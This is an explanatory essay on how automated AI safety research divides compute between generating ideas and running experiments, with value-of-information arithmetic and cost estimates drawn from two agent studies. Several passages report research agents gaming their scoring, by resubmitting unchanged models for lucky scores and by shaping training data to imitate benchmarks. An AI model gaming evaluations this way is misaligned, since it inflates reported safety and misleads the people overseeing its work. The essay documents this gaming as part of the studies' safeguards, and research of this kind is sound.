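# Dividing compute between generating ideas and running experiments in automated AI safety research

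## The decision and the terms it needs

Automated AI safety research uses AI systems to find and test ways of making other AI systems safer. The system that does this work, called a research agent, proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human help. A typical task is to find a training method that makes a language model less likely to deceive its users without making it worse at mathematics or following instructions.

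The work uses compute, the processor time needed to train or run AI models. Whoever runs the agent has to decide how to divide that compute among ideation, screening, and tests. Ideation is everything the agent does to produce and specify candidate ideas before any of them is tested. Screening is judging ideas without running them, in order to choose which to test. A test is an experiment that gives evidence about one idea, usually by training a model and scoring it.

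The problem is older than language models. In the early 2000s, Ross King's group built Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to tell them apart, and ran those experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Adam worked in a narrow domain with a structured set of hypotheses, whereas a language model can quickly write many hypotheses on almost anything. King thinks many of these are worthless, which makes selecting hypotheses as important as generating them.

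### The research loop and its budget

A research agent works in a loop of proposing ideas, screening them, testing them and interpreting the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built such a loop for ten safety problems, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Four agents first compile a survey of earlier methods. Five research agents then work in parallel on one problem. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the best as a short paper. A separate model checks the code against the rules. The agent then trains a small target model within a fixed compute allowance, an independent evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes to a shared forum where the other agents can build on it. The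 cycle then restarts in a fresh session and repeats for up to 48 hours or until scores stop rising.

The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) instead runs one experiment at a time and changes one variable in each. Before each run, it writes down its motivation, the relevant literature and the compute budget. Afterwards, it adds the result and a short interpretation. The designers chose this slower approach because parallel runs make it harder to tell which change caused which effect.

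Some set-ups let these steps draw on one budget, while others cap spending and runs separately. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent $500 of platform services per benchmark and let it divide the sum among generating data, training candidates and evaluating them. The agent sees the cost of every call and can check its balance at any time, so dividing the money becomes part of the research problem. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which concerns spacecraft control, separately caps language-model spending, the number of successful runs and elapsed time. Under caps like those, an agent that spends less on the language model cannot use the savings to run more experiments, because the person who set the caps has already decided the split, perhaps without meaning to.

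The split matters because neither ideas nor experiments are worth much alone. An untested idea gives no evidence, so an agent that uses all its compute to generate ideas ends with a long list and no reason to trust any item on it. Testing a poor idea also gives little evidence, because everyone expected it to fail. A larger budget does not remove the problem. When Meng and colleagues doubled the budget to $1,000, results improved in three of the four agent-benchmark combinations they tried.

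### What a test is worth

Decision theory has a measure for comparing the two kinds of spending. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one sees a piece of evidence first. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the concepts in detail in 1961. Ronald Howard gave them a memorable form in 1966, by asking what a building contractor should pay a spy for the lowest rival bid. Howard's definition, as *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) restates it, is the largest sum a decision maker would pay before becoming indifferent between having the information and going without. For someone neutral about risk, that price equals a difference between two averages:

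value of information = (expected payoff of the best decision after seeing the evidence, averaged over everything the evidence might show) − (expected payoff of the best decision now)

The difference is never negative, because a decision maker can always ignore the evidence. It is zero when no possible result would change the decision.

Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, define the expected value of perfect information as the gain from learning the truth exactly, and the expected value of sample information as the gain from a particular, imperfect study. Subtracting the study's cost from the expected value of sample information gives its net benefit. The value of perfect information is an upper bound on the value of sample information. *Beyond expected values* (2023) points out that this bound is useful even when the available measurements are poor, because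 a study that costs more than perfect information is worth cannot be worth running.

Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of working, is worth $1,000 if it works, and costs $200 to adopt either way. Adopting it untested would return $100 on average, which is less than the $200 cost, so without a test the best decision is to drop the idea, for a payoff of zero.

Suppose a perfect test of an idea costs $60. There is a one in ten chance that the test shows the idea works, in which case adopting it yields $800. Otherwise, the idea can be dropped at no cost. The test therefore yields $80 on average, which is $20 more than its fee.

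An imperfect test might detect 80% of good ideas and also pass 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 such ideas, ten are good and ninety are bad, so the test passes eight good ideas and nine bad ones. Adopting all 17 costs $3,400 and brings in $8,000, a gain of $4,600, or $46 per idea. At a price of $60, each use of the test loses $14. The test is worth $34 less per idea than a perfect one, $16 because it misses good ideas and $18 because it passes bad ones.

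The value also depends on the idea under test. Here are the same two tests applied to ideas with different chances of working:

| Chance that the idea works | Value of the perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $16 | $0 |
| 5% | $40 | $13 |
| 10% | $80 | $46 |
| 20% | $160 | $112 |
| 50% | $100 | $10 |

When an idea has a 2% chance of working, the imperfect test has no value. A pass raises that chance to only 14%, below the 20% at which adoption breaks even, so the buyer would drop the idea whatever the result. At 50%, the test has little value because the idea is good enough to adopt untested, and even a failed test leaves only a weak case for dropping it. Tests are most valuable in between, where the decision is close.

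The imperfect test is worth its $60 fee once the idea's chance of working passes about 12%, so better ideation or screening can change whether to buy it. If better screening raised the typical candidate's chance from 10% to 13%, the test would become worth buying at the same price, though the screening costs money too. In practice, the agent has to estimate this chance itself, and if it overrates its own ideas, it will buy the wrong tests.

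### Choosing tests in sequence

A real agent has many ideas and many possible tests, and it can wait for one result before choosing the next experiment. Statisticians call this sequential design, in contrast to batch design, which fixes every experiment in advance. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) distinguishes the two by feedback, since no result in a batch can affect the design of any other experiment.

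Feedback saves money even in a very small case. Suppose we have two independent ideas like the one above, need only one that works, and can test each perfectly for $60. Testing both at once costs $120. The chance that at least one works is 19%, worth $152 on average, so the expected net gain is $32. Testing the second idea only if the first fails gives the same 19% chance, but lowers the expected cost to $114 and raises the expected net gain to $38.

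For longer sequences, King gives the ideal rule as a recurrence. Let H stand for the hypotheses still open, together with their current probabilities. Let e be a possible experiment, c(e) its cost and o one of its possible outcomes. V(H) is the lowest expected cost of settling the question from here:

V(H) = minₑ [ c(e) + Σₒ P(o | e, H) · V(Hₑ,ₒ) ]

Hₑ,ₒ is what remains open after experiment e has produced outcome o, and V is zero once nothing left needs to be distinguished. The best next experiment minimises the resources it uses plus the average resources needed to finish afterwards. The same formula gives each of those later amounts, so the calculation has to follow every branch to its end. An agent with a fixed number of experiments left can use a similar recursion that maximises the expected usefulness of the data it ends up with.

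The number of branches quickly becomes unmanageable. With ten available experiments and two outcomes each, one step has 20 branches, five steps have 3.2 million and ten steps have about ten trillion. King cites a 1976 proof by Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest that finding the optimal tree is computationally intractable in general. Research on AI models is even harder to plan this way because outcomes are scores on a continuous scale, the agent invents new experiments as it goes, and the true explanation may not be among its initial hypotheses.

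Practical systems therefore approximate. The simplest approach is greedy, choosing the experiment that looks best now and ignoring the ones that will follow. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that this is easy to implement and suits cases where the number of experiments is unknown. A somewhat more careful agent looks a few steps ahead, but *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) warns that such a short horizon can still strike the wrong balance between exploring unfamiliar options and exploiting ones that already look good.

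Rough methods can still be useful. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), King's group compared ways of choosing yeast experiments. Choosing intelligently cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. But the group had a detailed logical model of the pathway it was studying, and safety researchers seldom have anything comparable. The result shows that the order of experiments can matter a great deal, but it can't be used to estimate how much a research agent would save.

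### Proxies, validity and noise

The worked example assumed a test that bears directly on what the buyer wants to know. Safety tests usually measure a proxy, which is a quantity, such as a benchmark score, that stands in for the safety property one cares about. For deception, that property is whether a model will mislead people in real use. Chen and colleagues name MASK, a public benchmark, as a proxy for it, and they define the failure as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. The MASK score covers the situations that the benchmark's designers wrote down, and users will put the model in others.

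Validity is the correlation between the proxy and the real property across the ideas being compared. It is high if the methods that most improve the benchmark score also most reduce deception in use. Validity depends on the ideas as well as the benchmark. A deception benchmark may rank methods well when they all aim at honesty in general, but if the comparison also includes a few methods that teach the model to recognise benchmark-style questions, the same benchmark may rank those highest.

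Noise is the variation in a test's result when the same test is repeated. Training a model and sampling its answers both involve random choices, so a method may score 61 on one run and 66 on the next with nothing else changed.

Chen and colleagues found both problems when they monitored 1,601 runs of their agents' work and excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. Some agents exploited noise by resubmitting an unchanged method, which can score higher by luck. Others made the score less valid by building training data to imitate the benchmark, which raises the score without a matching gain in safety.

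In the worked example, noise and low validity both make a test miss good ideas and pass bad ones, but they need different remedies. Averaging four independent runs halves the noise, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. Repeating runs does not improve validity, because every run measures the same wrong thing. King makes this point about laboratory instruments, where repetition reduces random error but not systematic bias, and recommends measuring by independent methods that fail in different ways. Chen and colleagues similarly found that agents optimising a single benchmark did not produce results that generalised, so the main experiments used three to five benchmarks per problem, plus a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw.

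Some safety properties are hard to measure for more specific reasons, such as rarity. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will show no misbehaviour about 90% of the time. A tester would need roughly 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to tell which of two methods reduces it further.

Other failures appear only in long tasks, such as when an agent has worked for hours and meets an obstacle it could get around by breaking a rule. Each observation then requires a whole task. If that task takes eight hours and a benchmark question takes a minute, the same machine time yields one observation instead of 480. Chen and colleagues simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, but even the longest are short compared with the work that people now give to agents.

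The hardest properties to test depend on human judgement. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these with scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check) and with drawing out what a model knows but does not report, where a person has to judge whether an idea has worked. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that this reliance on human judgement makes automated research dangerous, because flawed judgement can let the agent's errors pass undetected. Running more experiments does not help if the same flawed judgement is used to score them all.

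## Price an idea and a test: what two automated alignment studies spent

In the worked example, each test cost $60 and the ideas cost nothing. But an agent also uses paid compute when it reads papers, compares candidate methods, writes code and works out why a run failed. People often treat ideas as free in automated research because a language model can write a hundred of them in the time it takes to run one experiment. The costs of ideas and tests also vary widely between projects.

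In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two studies in which agents looked for better ways to train small models. Both include enough detail to estimate some of these prices, once we decide what to count.

### A ledger in four units

A record of what automated research uses needs to include tokens, GPU hours, elapsed time and human hours. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and model providers charge for each one. GPU hours measure time on the processors that train and run AI models. Elapsed time is how long the work takes by the clock. Human hours are the time people spend building benchmarks, suggesting ideas and checking results.

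Each entry also needs a label for its purpose, because an agent uses tokens at every stage. Reading a paper belongs to ideation, ranking candidate methods belongs to screening, and fixing a crashed training run belongs to the test. A single figure for "agent cost" hides this division. With the labels in place, two sums give the prices:

price of an idea = tokens × price per token + human hours × hourly wage

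price of a test = GPU hours × price per GPU hour + tokens × price per token + human hours × hourly wage

Neither sum includes elapsed time. Five agents working in parallel for an hour use five agent-hours of tokens but only one hour of the time before the deadline. A project can therefore run out of either time or money first.

Some costs, such as building a benchmark or surveying earlier research, come once per project. They belong in the total but don't affect whether to test one more idea. If an agent spends $100 on a survey and then tests a hundred ideas, dropping the last idea saves none of the $100.

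### What $18,000 bought

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, put nine agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, which aims to train a strong model well using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for a problem people may face later, that of supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion. On the main task, the student predicted which of two chat replies people preferred.

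The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and that of a student trained on correct labels. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 0.97 of it within five days. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, those results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

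The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of that 0.97 may come from picking whatever happened to suit the test questions. Results on other datasets are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline on code. The runner-up recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method relying on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

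The nine agents worked for a total of 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. That sum covers both tokens and model training, so it doesn't show how much was spent on each. Training's share depends heavily on how many GPUs each agent used. In late November 2026, Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* listed the H200, a widely used Nvidia GPU, at $5.40 an hour. If each agent had kept one H200 busy for the whole project at that price, training would have cost $4,320, or 24% of the total. With four H200s per agent, it would have cost $17,280, or 96%.

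Even within this project, some tests needed much more compute than others. Wen and colleagues chose small models so that each training run would take less than two hours, but some methods needed many runs. One method trained 16 copies of the student and combined their predictions, recovering 0.93 of the gap. Another trained a single copy, first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident and then on all of them, and recovered 0.68. An agent that sets its compute budget by the number of ideas will exceed it if it assumes these two methods need the same amount.

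The $18,000 also leaves out human work. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making the tasks hard to game, and they still had to detect and disqualify entries in which the agents gamed the scoring. On the human side, two people working seven eight-hour days would put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic later paid outside researchers, that comes to $16,800 before compute. On this rough estimate, the agents were no cheaper than the people, but they got much further and left the people free for other work.

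### Different ways to pay for ideas

The cheapest improvement Wen and colleagues found was to give each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to one agent, and changing the weight of different training examples to another. A team of nine agents with such directions improved faster and finished higher than a team of nine without them. According to Anthropic, the undirected team still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline.

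To see why directions helped, the researchers had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed agents kept proposing a wider range of methods. This comparison covers only one team of each kind, so it doesn't show the average size of the benefit, but a few sentences of direction cost almost nothing.

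Progress was much worse in a different version, where Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any agent ran an experiment. The pool was heavily concentrated in a few families of ideas, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced that problem without removing it. Many ideas also sounded sensible but failed in practice, and an agent committed to the pool kept spending compute on them after early results had given it reason to move on.

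Agents did worse with a fixed workflow than when they chose their own steps. The workflow took every idea through planning, coding, a brief check that the code ran, and full training. Without the workflow, agents often designed a quick, small experiment to check the assumption behind an idea, and ran full training only if the assumption held. These experiments are partly screening and partly testing, because they use GPU time but their main purpose is to show whether a larger test is worth running.

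Tokens spent on reading results can also keep an idea from being discarded. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with an evolutionary search, which keeps and alters ideas based only on their scores. If training becomes unstable and the score collapses, such a search may drop the whole approach, whereas an agent that reads the training log can find the fault, change a setting and run the idea again. The findings on idea pools, workflows and evolutionary search come from development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

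Chen and colleagues, whose agents worked on ten safety failures, got a different result when they supplied directions. They compared 30 runs that started from human safety researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and both groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, Chen and colleagues also tried giving five agents a different human idea each. Those teams began with a wider range of methods, but this advantage disappeared after about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

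The two studies' findings may differ because their agents started with different information. Chen and colleagues' agents all read a survey of earlier methods, which may have given them the variety that Wen and colleagues had to assign. Chen and colleagues' agents could also abandon a human idea after a fair test. Chen and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point because they repeated each condition many times, but that evidence covers only their own set-up.

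The survey may have been worthwhile. On sycophancy, agents with a survey but no internet access closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20.7% for agents with neither. The score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the forum where agents shared results was removed. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeats of the same condition varied by more than these differences.

Chen and colleagues also tried filtering proposals for novelty. A second model judged how surprising each proposal was, and the agent could train only those above a threshold. A rejected proposal used tokens but no training time. On the benchmarks, the filtered runs matched or beat the unfiltered ones. In a separate audit, the winning method was much safer than usual on power seeking but worse than usual on sycophancy, so the filter changed what the agents found without reliably improving it.

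In another sycophancy experiment, generating more methods did not make up for restricting how the agents could train the model. They could use any permitted training data but had to use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. That run produced the most methods in the comparison but closed only 4.5% of the gap, while the unrestricted run closed 26.4%. Allowing a second technique, in which the model learns from its own outputs under better conditions, raised the restricted score to 18.7%.

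### What one method cost

Chen and colleagues priced inference (running a language model to produce text) separately, at about $4 per agent-hour, which allows a rough estimate of the price per method. For each safety failure, five agents worked for up to 48 hours, so inference cost at most about $960 for 240 agent-hours. A typical run scored roughly 150 methods, so each method took, on average, up to about 1.6 agent-hours and $6.40 of inference.

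The $6.40 covers the agent's work through the whole loop, from reading to interpreting the result, so it is more than the price of an idea alone. A candidate that the agent considers and drops must cost less than one it carries through. But the figure leaves out the tokens the study spent on using models to survey the literature, check code and grade answers, which a full account of costs would include.

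Each method then trained for about 30 minutes on one H200, which costs $2.70 at Nebius' price. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists H200s reserved in advance at $5.97 to $6.87 an hour, and Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) covers both cheaper and more expensive options. The last column below shows how much GPU time would make a test cost as much as the $6.40 of inference.

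| H200 rental | Price per hour | Half an hour | GPU time worth $6.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvislabs, interruptible | $2.29 | $1.15 | 168 minutes |
| Jarvislabs, on demand | $4.59 | $2.30 | 84 minutes |
| Nebius, on demand | $5.40 | $2.70 | 71 minutes |
| AWS, highest reserved price | $6.87 | $3.43 | 56 minutes |
| Large cloud providers, on demand | about $10.60 | $5.30 | 36 minutes |

Evaluation adds to this cost. Each trained model was tested on three to five safety benchmarks, averaging around 200 examples each, and on 700 general ability questions, which took minutes on one GPU. If the whole evaluation took as long as training, which is probably an overestimate, a test would use one H200 hour and cost $5.40 at Nebius' price, still a dollar less than generating the idea.

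That one-dollar margin is thin, because some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and a thousand grades at a tenth of a cent each would erase it. It is safer to conclude that generating ideas and testing them cost about the same here, and that generating ideas quite possibly cost more. Either way, it would be wrong to plan this project without budgeting for ideas.

Paying for idle GPUs could reverse the result. At 30 minutes each, 150 training runs need 75 GPU hours. If the owner reserved one H200 per agent for the full 48 hours, including the time the agents spent thinking, the bill would cover 240 GPU hours, or $1,296 at Nebius' price. That is $8.64 per method, more than the inference cost.

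GPU prices should also be quoted with a date, because they change. In January 2026, AWS raised the hourly price of a reserved machine with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. By August, AWS was charging $47.76, 38% more than before the January rise. Prices can change much faster. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H200 at $6.88 an hour on 28 November, up 14.7% in a week.

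Knowing what an idea and a test each cost helps researchers decide how much to spend on screening. Suppose a careful check of a proposal costs $2 in tokens. If the test costs $4, the check saves money only if it rejects more than half of all proposals, even if it never rejects a good one. If the test costs $200, the check saves money once it rejects more than 1%.

### What the $960 achieved

Chen and colleagues measured progress as the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. For each failure, they combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of a method that does well on some and badly on others. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

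The results ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success. Chen and colleagues scored 221 methods on sycophancy and only 44 on reward hacking, so the number of attempts is a poor predictor of how far a search will get. Across the ten failures, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. At that rate, a full $960 run would spend $240 on the first four fifths of the improvement and $720 on the last fifth.

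The gains extended beyond the benchmarks the agents had optimised. The top method for every failure beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The researchers applied the leading method with the best held-out score to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The chosen methods also beat the untrained model in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents difficult conversations for another and a judge scores the second model's behaviour.

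Scoring against several benchmarks made each test cost more, but the result would have been nearly worthless without it. When agents worked on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model, using only one benchmark, their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the other two benchmarks in the set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

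The last part of a search may also have improved safety less than its scores suggest. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four methods each for deception and prompt injection, taken from different points on the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement had come by the middle of the leaderboard. Eight methods are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers leave the question open.

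The check on general ability used little compute, but it was weak. It rejected a method only if the trained model's likely range of scores on a test lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods for all ten failures lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet all ten passed. Halving the smallest drop the check can detect would take about four times as many questions.

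Of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers caught, 26 involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting avoids most of the $6.40 spent on thinking for a new method, so it costs less than half as much. Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

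### The price of human ideas

Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea, so an idea cost up to $1,200. The team then implemented each idea and did three training runs. At Nebius' price, the three runs cost $8.10, less than 1% of that maximum. When people supply the ideas, there is little reason to save money on a test of this size.

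On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so, or 32 agent-hours and $128 of inference. The times ranged from almost no time on reward hacking to 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. For three of the failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

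The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They saw the result of each attempt and could improve on it, while the human researchers never saw a score, so a person whose method narrowly failed the ability check could not fix it. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

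One published comparison overstates the agents' lead over human researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception while human researchers closed 20%, but the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, whereas the 20% averages all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human idea, the agents lead by 20%. The study gives good evidence that agents can produce many useful methods cheaply, but it does not show that they would outperform people who could also run experiments.

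### When the test costs more than the thinking

Chen and colleagues also ran a version of the search with a very different balance of costs. They had 12 agents train a 32-billion-parameter model for seven days, and another 12 do the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Each agent had eight H100s, older Nvidia GPUs that Nebius rents for $4.50 an hour each. At that price, each agent's hardware cost $36 an hour, compared with about $4 for its inference.

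Over the week, each team used 16,128 GPU hours, worth about $72,600, and roughly $8,100 of inference. The agents submitted 341 versions of the smaller model and 227 of the larger. The table compares these costs with those of the main study. The main study's costs per test include an assumed zero to 30 minutes of evaluation after each training run. The costs per test for the large models exclude any separate hardware for scoring.

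| Source of the idea and size of the model | Price of the idea | Price of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, 2 to 7 billion parameters | $6.40 | $2.70 to $5.40 |
| Human researcher, 2 to 7 billion parameters | up to $1,200 | $8.10 to $16.20 for three runs |
| Agent, 32 billion parameters | $24 | $213 |
| Agent, 72 billion parameters | $36 | $320 |

Ideas cost more on the large models because each agent got through fewer of them per hour, probably in part because it spent longer waiting for training and scoring. The cost of a test rose far more. An extra $5 spent thinking about a method is nearly the price of another test on a small model, but less than 2% of the price of one on the 72-billion-parameter model, where even a slight improvement in the choice of methods could repay it.

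The researchers also reduced the evaluation needed by rating all ten failures from a single Petri audit of 548 conversations. Separate benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations for every submission. Average Petri scores fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger.

On the larger model, the winning version appeared 80 hours before the end of the week-long run, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. Those 80 hours cost about $38,400 at the prices above. Some of that searching was unavoidable, since nobody knew at the time that the best version had already been found. But misjudging when to stop costs far more on the larger model than on a small one, where a whole 48-hour run uses at most $960 of inference.

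On the smaller model, the best version that passed every check scored 21.6 on a scale that rewards progress on all ten failures. Another version scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it also refused more harmless requests. Without this check, a comparison of spending and safety scores would have made the rejected version look like better value.

### From small models to production

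Cheap tests on small models are most useful if the best methods also work on the large models that companies release. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and combines this with the strong model's initial predictions. It had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. On Sonnet 4, it raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

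Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's opinions poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. They tested a single idea, so the trial can't show how often such methods fail to transfer, but it does show that the cost per method on small models can understate the cost of a useful result. If only one in ten methods that succeeded on small models also worked in production, each success would require ten small-model searches and ten production trials, and the trials could easily cost more than the searches.

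Chen and colleagues avoided the transfer problem by searching directly on a production-scale model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of its safety training. To limit the time and compute each attempt needed, Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, or a little over an hour each. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

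The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The two aren't directly comparable, because production training has to deal with many problems beyond the ten in the trial. Sonnet 5 was also optimising the same kind of audit that produced the final score, whereas the small-model study kept Petri aside as an independent check. The number of examples is also only part of the cost. The published results don't include the GPU cost of training and auditing more than 50 versions of a frontier model, which could well be many times the cost of coming up with them.

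## Estimate what more ideas are worth

Generating another idea is worthwhile only if it might beat the best one so far, and that becomes less likely as a search goes on. If an agent draws ideas independently from the same source, each is equally likely to be the best. So the 11th idea has a 1 in 11 chance of beating the first ten, and the 101st has a 1 in 101 chance of beating the first hundred. Doubling the number of ideas gives only an even chance of any improvement, however their quality is distributed.

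A long run without improvement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues' search on the 72-billion-parameter model ended with 112 submissions that failed to beat the best earlier one. If all 227 submissions had been equally likely to be the best, the best would have come that early about half the time. Agents that learn from their results should improve as they go, so the run is slightly stronger evidence than this calculation implies, but it doesn't prove that they had run out of good ideas.

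### What each doubling adds

The likely size of an improvement matters as well as its probability. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution and a test reveals each idea's quality exactly. The table gives the average quality of the best idea, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Independent ideas | Expected best | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per extra idea |
|---|---|---|---|
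| 25 | 1.97 | | |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.24 | 0.002 |

Each doubling of the number of ideas adds slightly less than the one before and costs twice as much. Suppose one standard deviation of quality is worth $2,000 and each idea costs $10 to produce and test, which is close to the cost on Chen and colleagues' small models. Going from 25 ideas to 50 gains $568 for $250. Going from 50 to 100 gains $517 for $500, and going from 100 to 200 gains $477 for $1,000. The best stopping point is about 75 ideas, but stopping at 50 or 100 loses only about $50. A rough estimate of the right number is therefore good enough, provided idea quality is normally distributed.

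The same arithmetic helps interpret progress curves, such as the fast early gains in Chen and colleagues' runs. If idea quality were normally distributed and the average idea achieved nothing, 150 independent ideas would produce almost the same curve. The first quarter of them would reach 81% of the final best, and the agents reached about 80%. So the fast early gains don't show whether the agents were learning or whether their later ideas were worse.

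### How rare successes change the answer

The next table compares four distributions of idea quality with the same average and standard deviation. They differ in the upper tail, which describes how common exceptionally good ideas are. The first is uniform, with quality spread evenly up to a hard ceiling. The second is normal. The third is exponential, so each equal step up in quality makes ideas rarer by the same factor. The fourth is a power law in which ideas twice as good are eight times as rare.

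| Independent ideas | Ceiling | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.60 | 1.97 | 2.82 | 2.86 |
| 50 | 1.66 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 200 | 1.71 | 2.75 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

If the value of ideas has a ceiling, the first 25 ideas provide nearly all the possible gain. Under the exponential distribution, each doubling of the number of ideas adds about 0.69. Under the power law, each doubling adds more than the last, although the gain per extra idea still falls.

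Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, worked on the same problem for companies that test several product designs and keep the most profitable. They used extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The best number of tests depends on the cost of a test, the spread of possible profits and the shape of the tail. For profits that follow an extreme-value distribution, the expected return after testing costs is highest at

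n* = (β · Γ(1 − ξ) ÷ c)^(1 ÷ (1 − ξ))

Here c is the cost of one test, β is the scale of the distribution, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The tail shape ξ is negative if quality has a ceiling, zero if the tail is like an exponential's, and positive if the tail follows a power law. The formula holds only if ξ is below one, because otherwise the expected best is infinite.

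If β is worth 100 tests, the formula recommends about 29 tests when ξ is −⅓, 100 when it is zero and about 1,580 when it is +⅓. Misjudging the tail can therefore matter much more than misjudging how much compute a test takes. The formula also assumes that every design is tested before anyone chooses one, so a team that can look at results along the way may be able to stop sooner.

The tail also affects how carefully to test each idea. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, studied experiments that compare versions of a product. If the tail is not too fat, they recommend a few large experiments that can detect small differences. If most of the gain comes from rare, unpredictable successes, they recommend a "lean" strategy of trying many ideas in smaller experiments.

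Suppose the budget is 100 training runs and the noise in one run has twice the standard deviation of idea quality. If quality is normally distributed, testing 100 ideas once each and keeping the top scorer gives an expected true quality of 1.12 standard deviations above average. Testing 25 ideas four times each gives 1.39, because repeated tests identify the good ideas more reliably.

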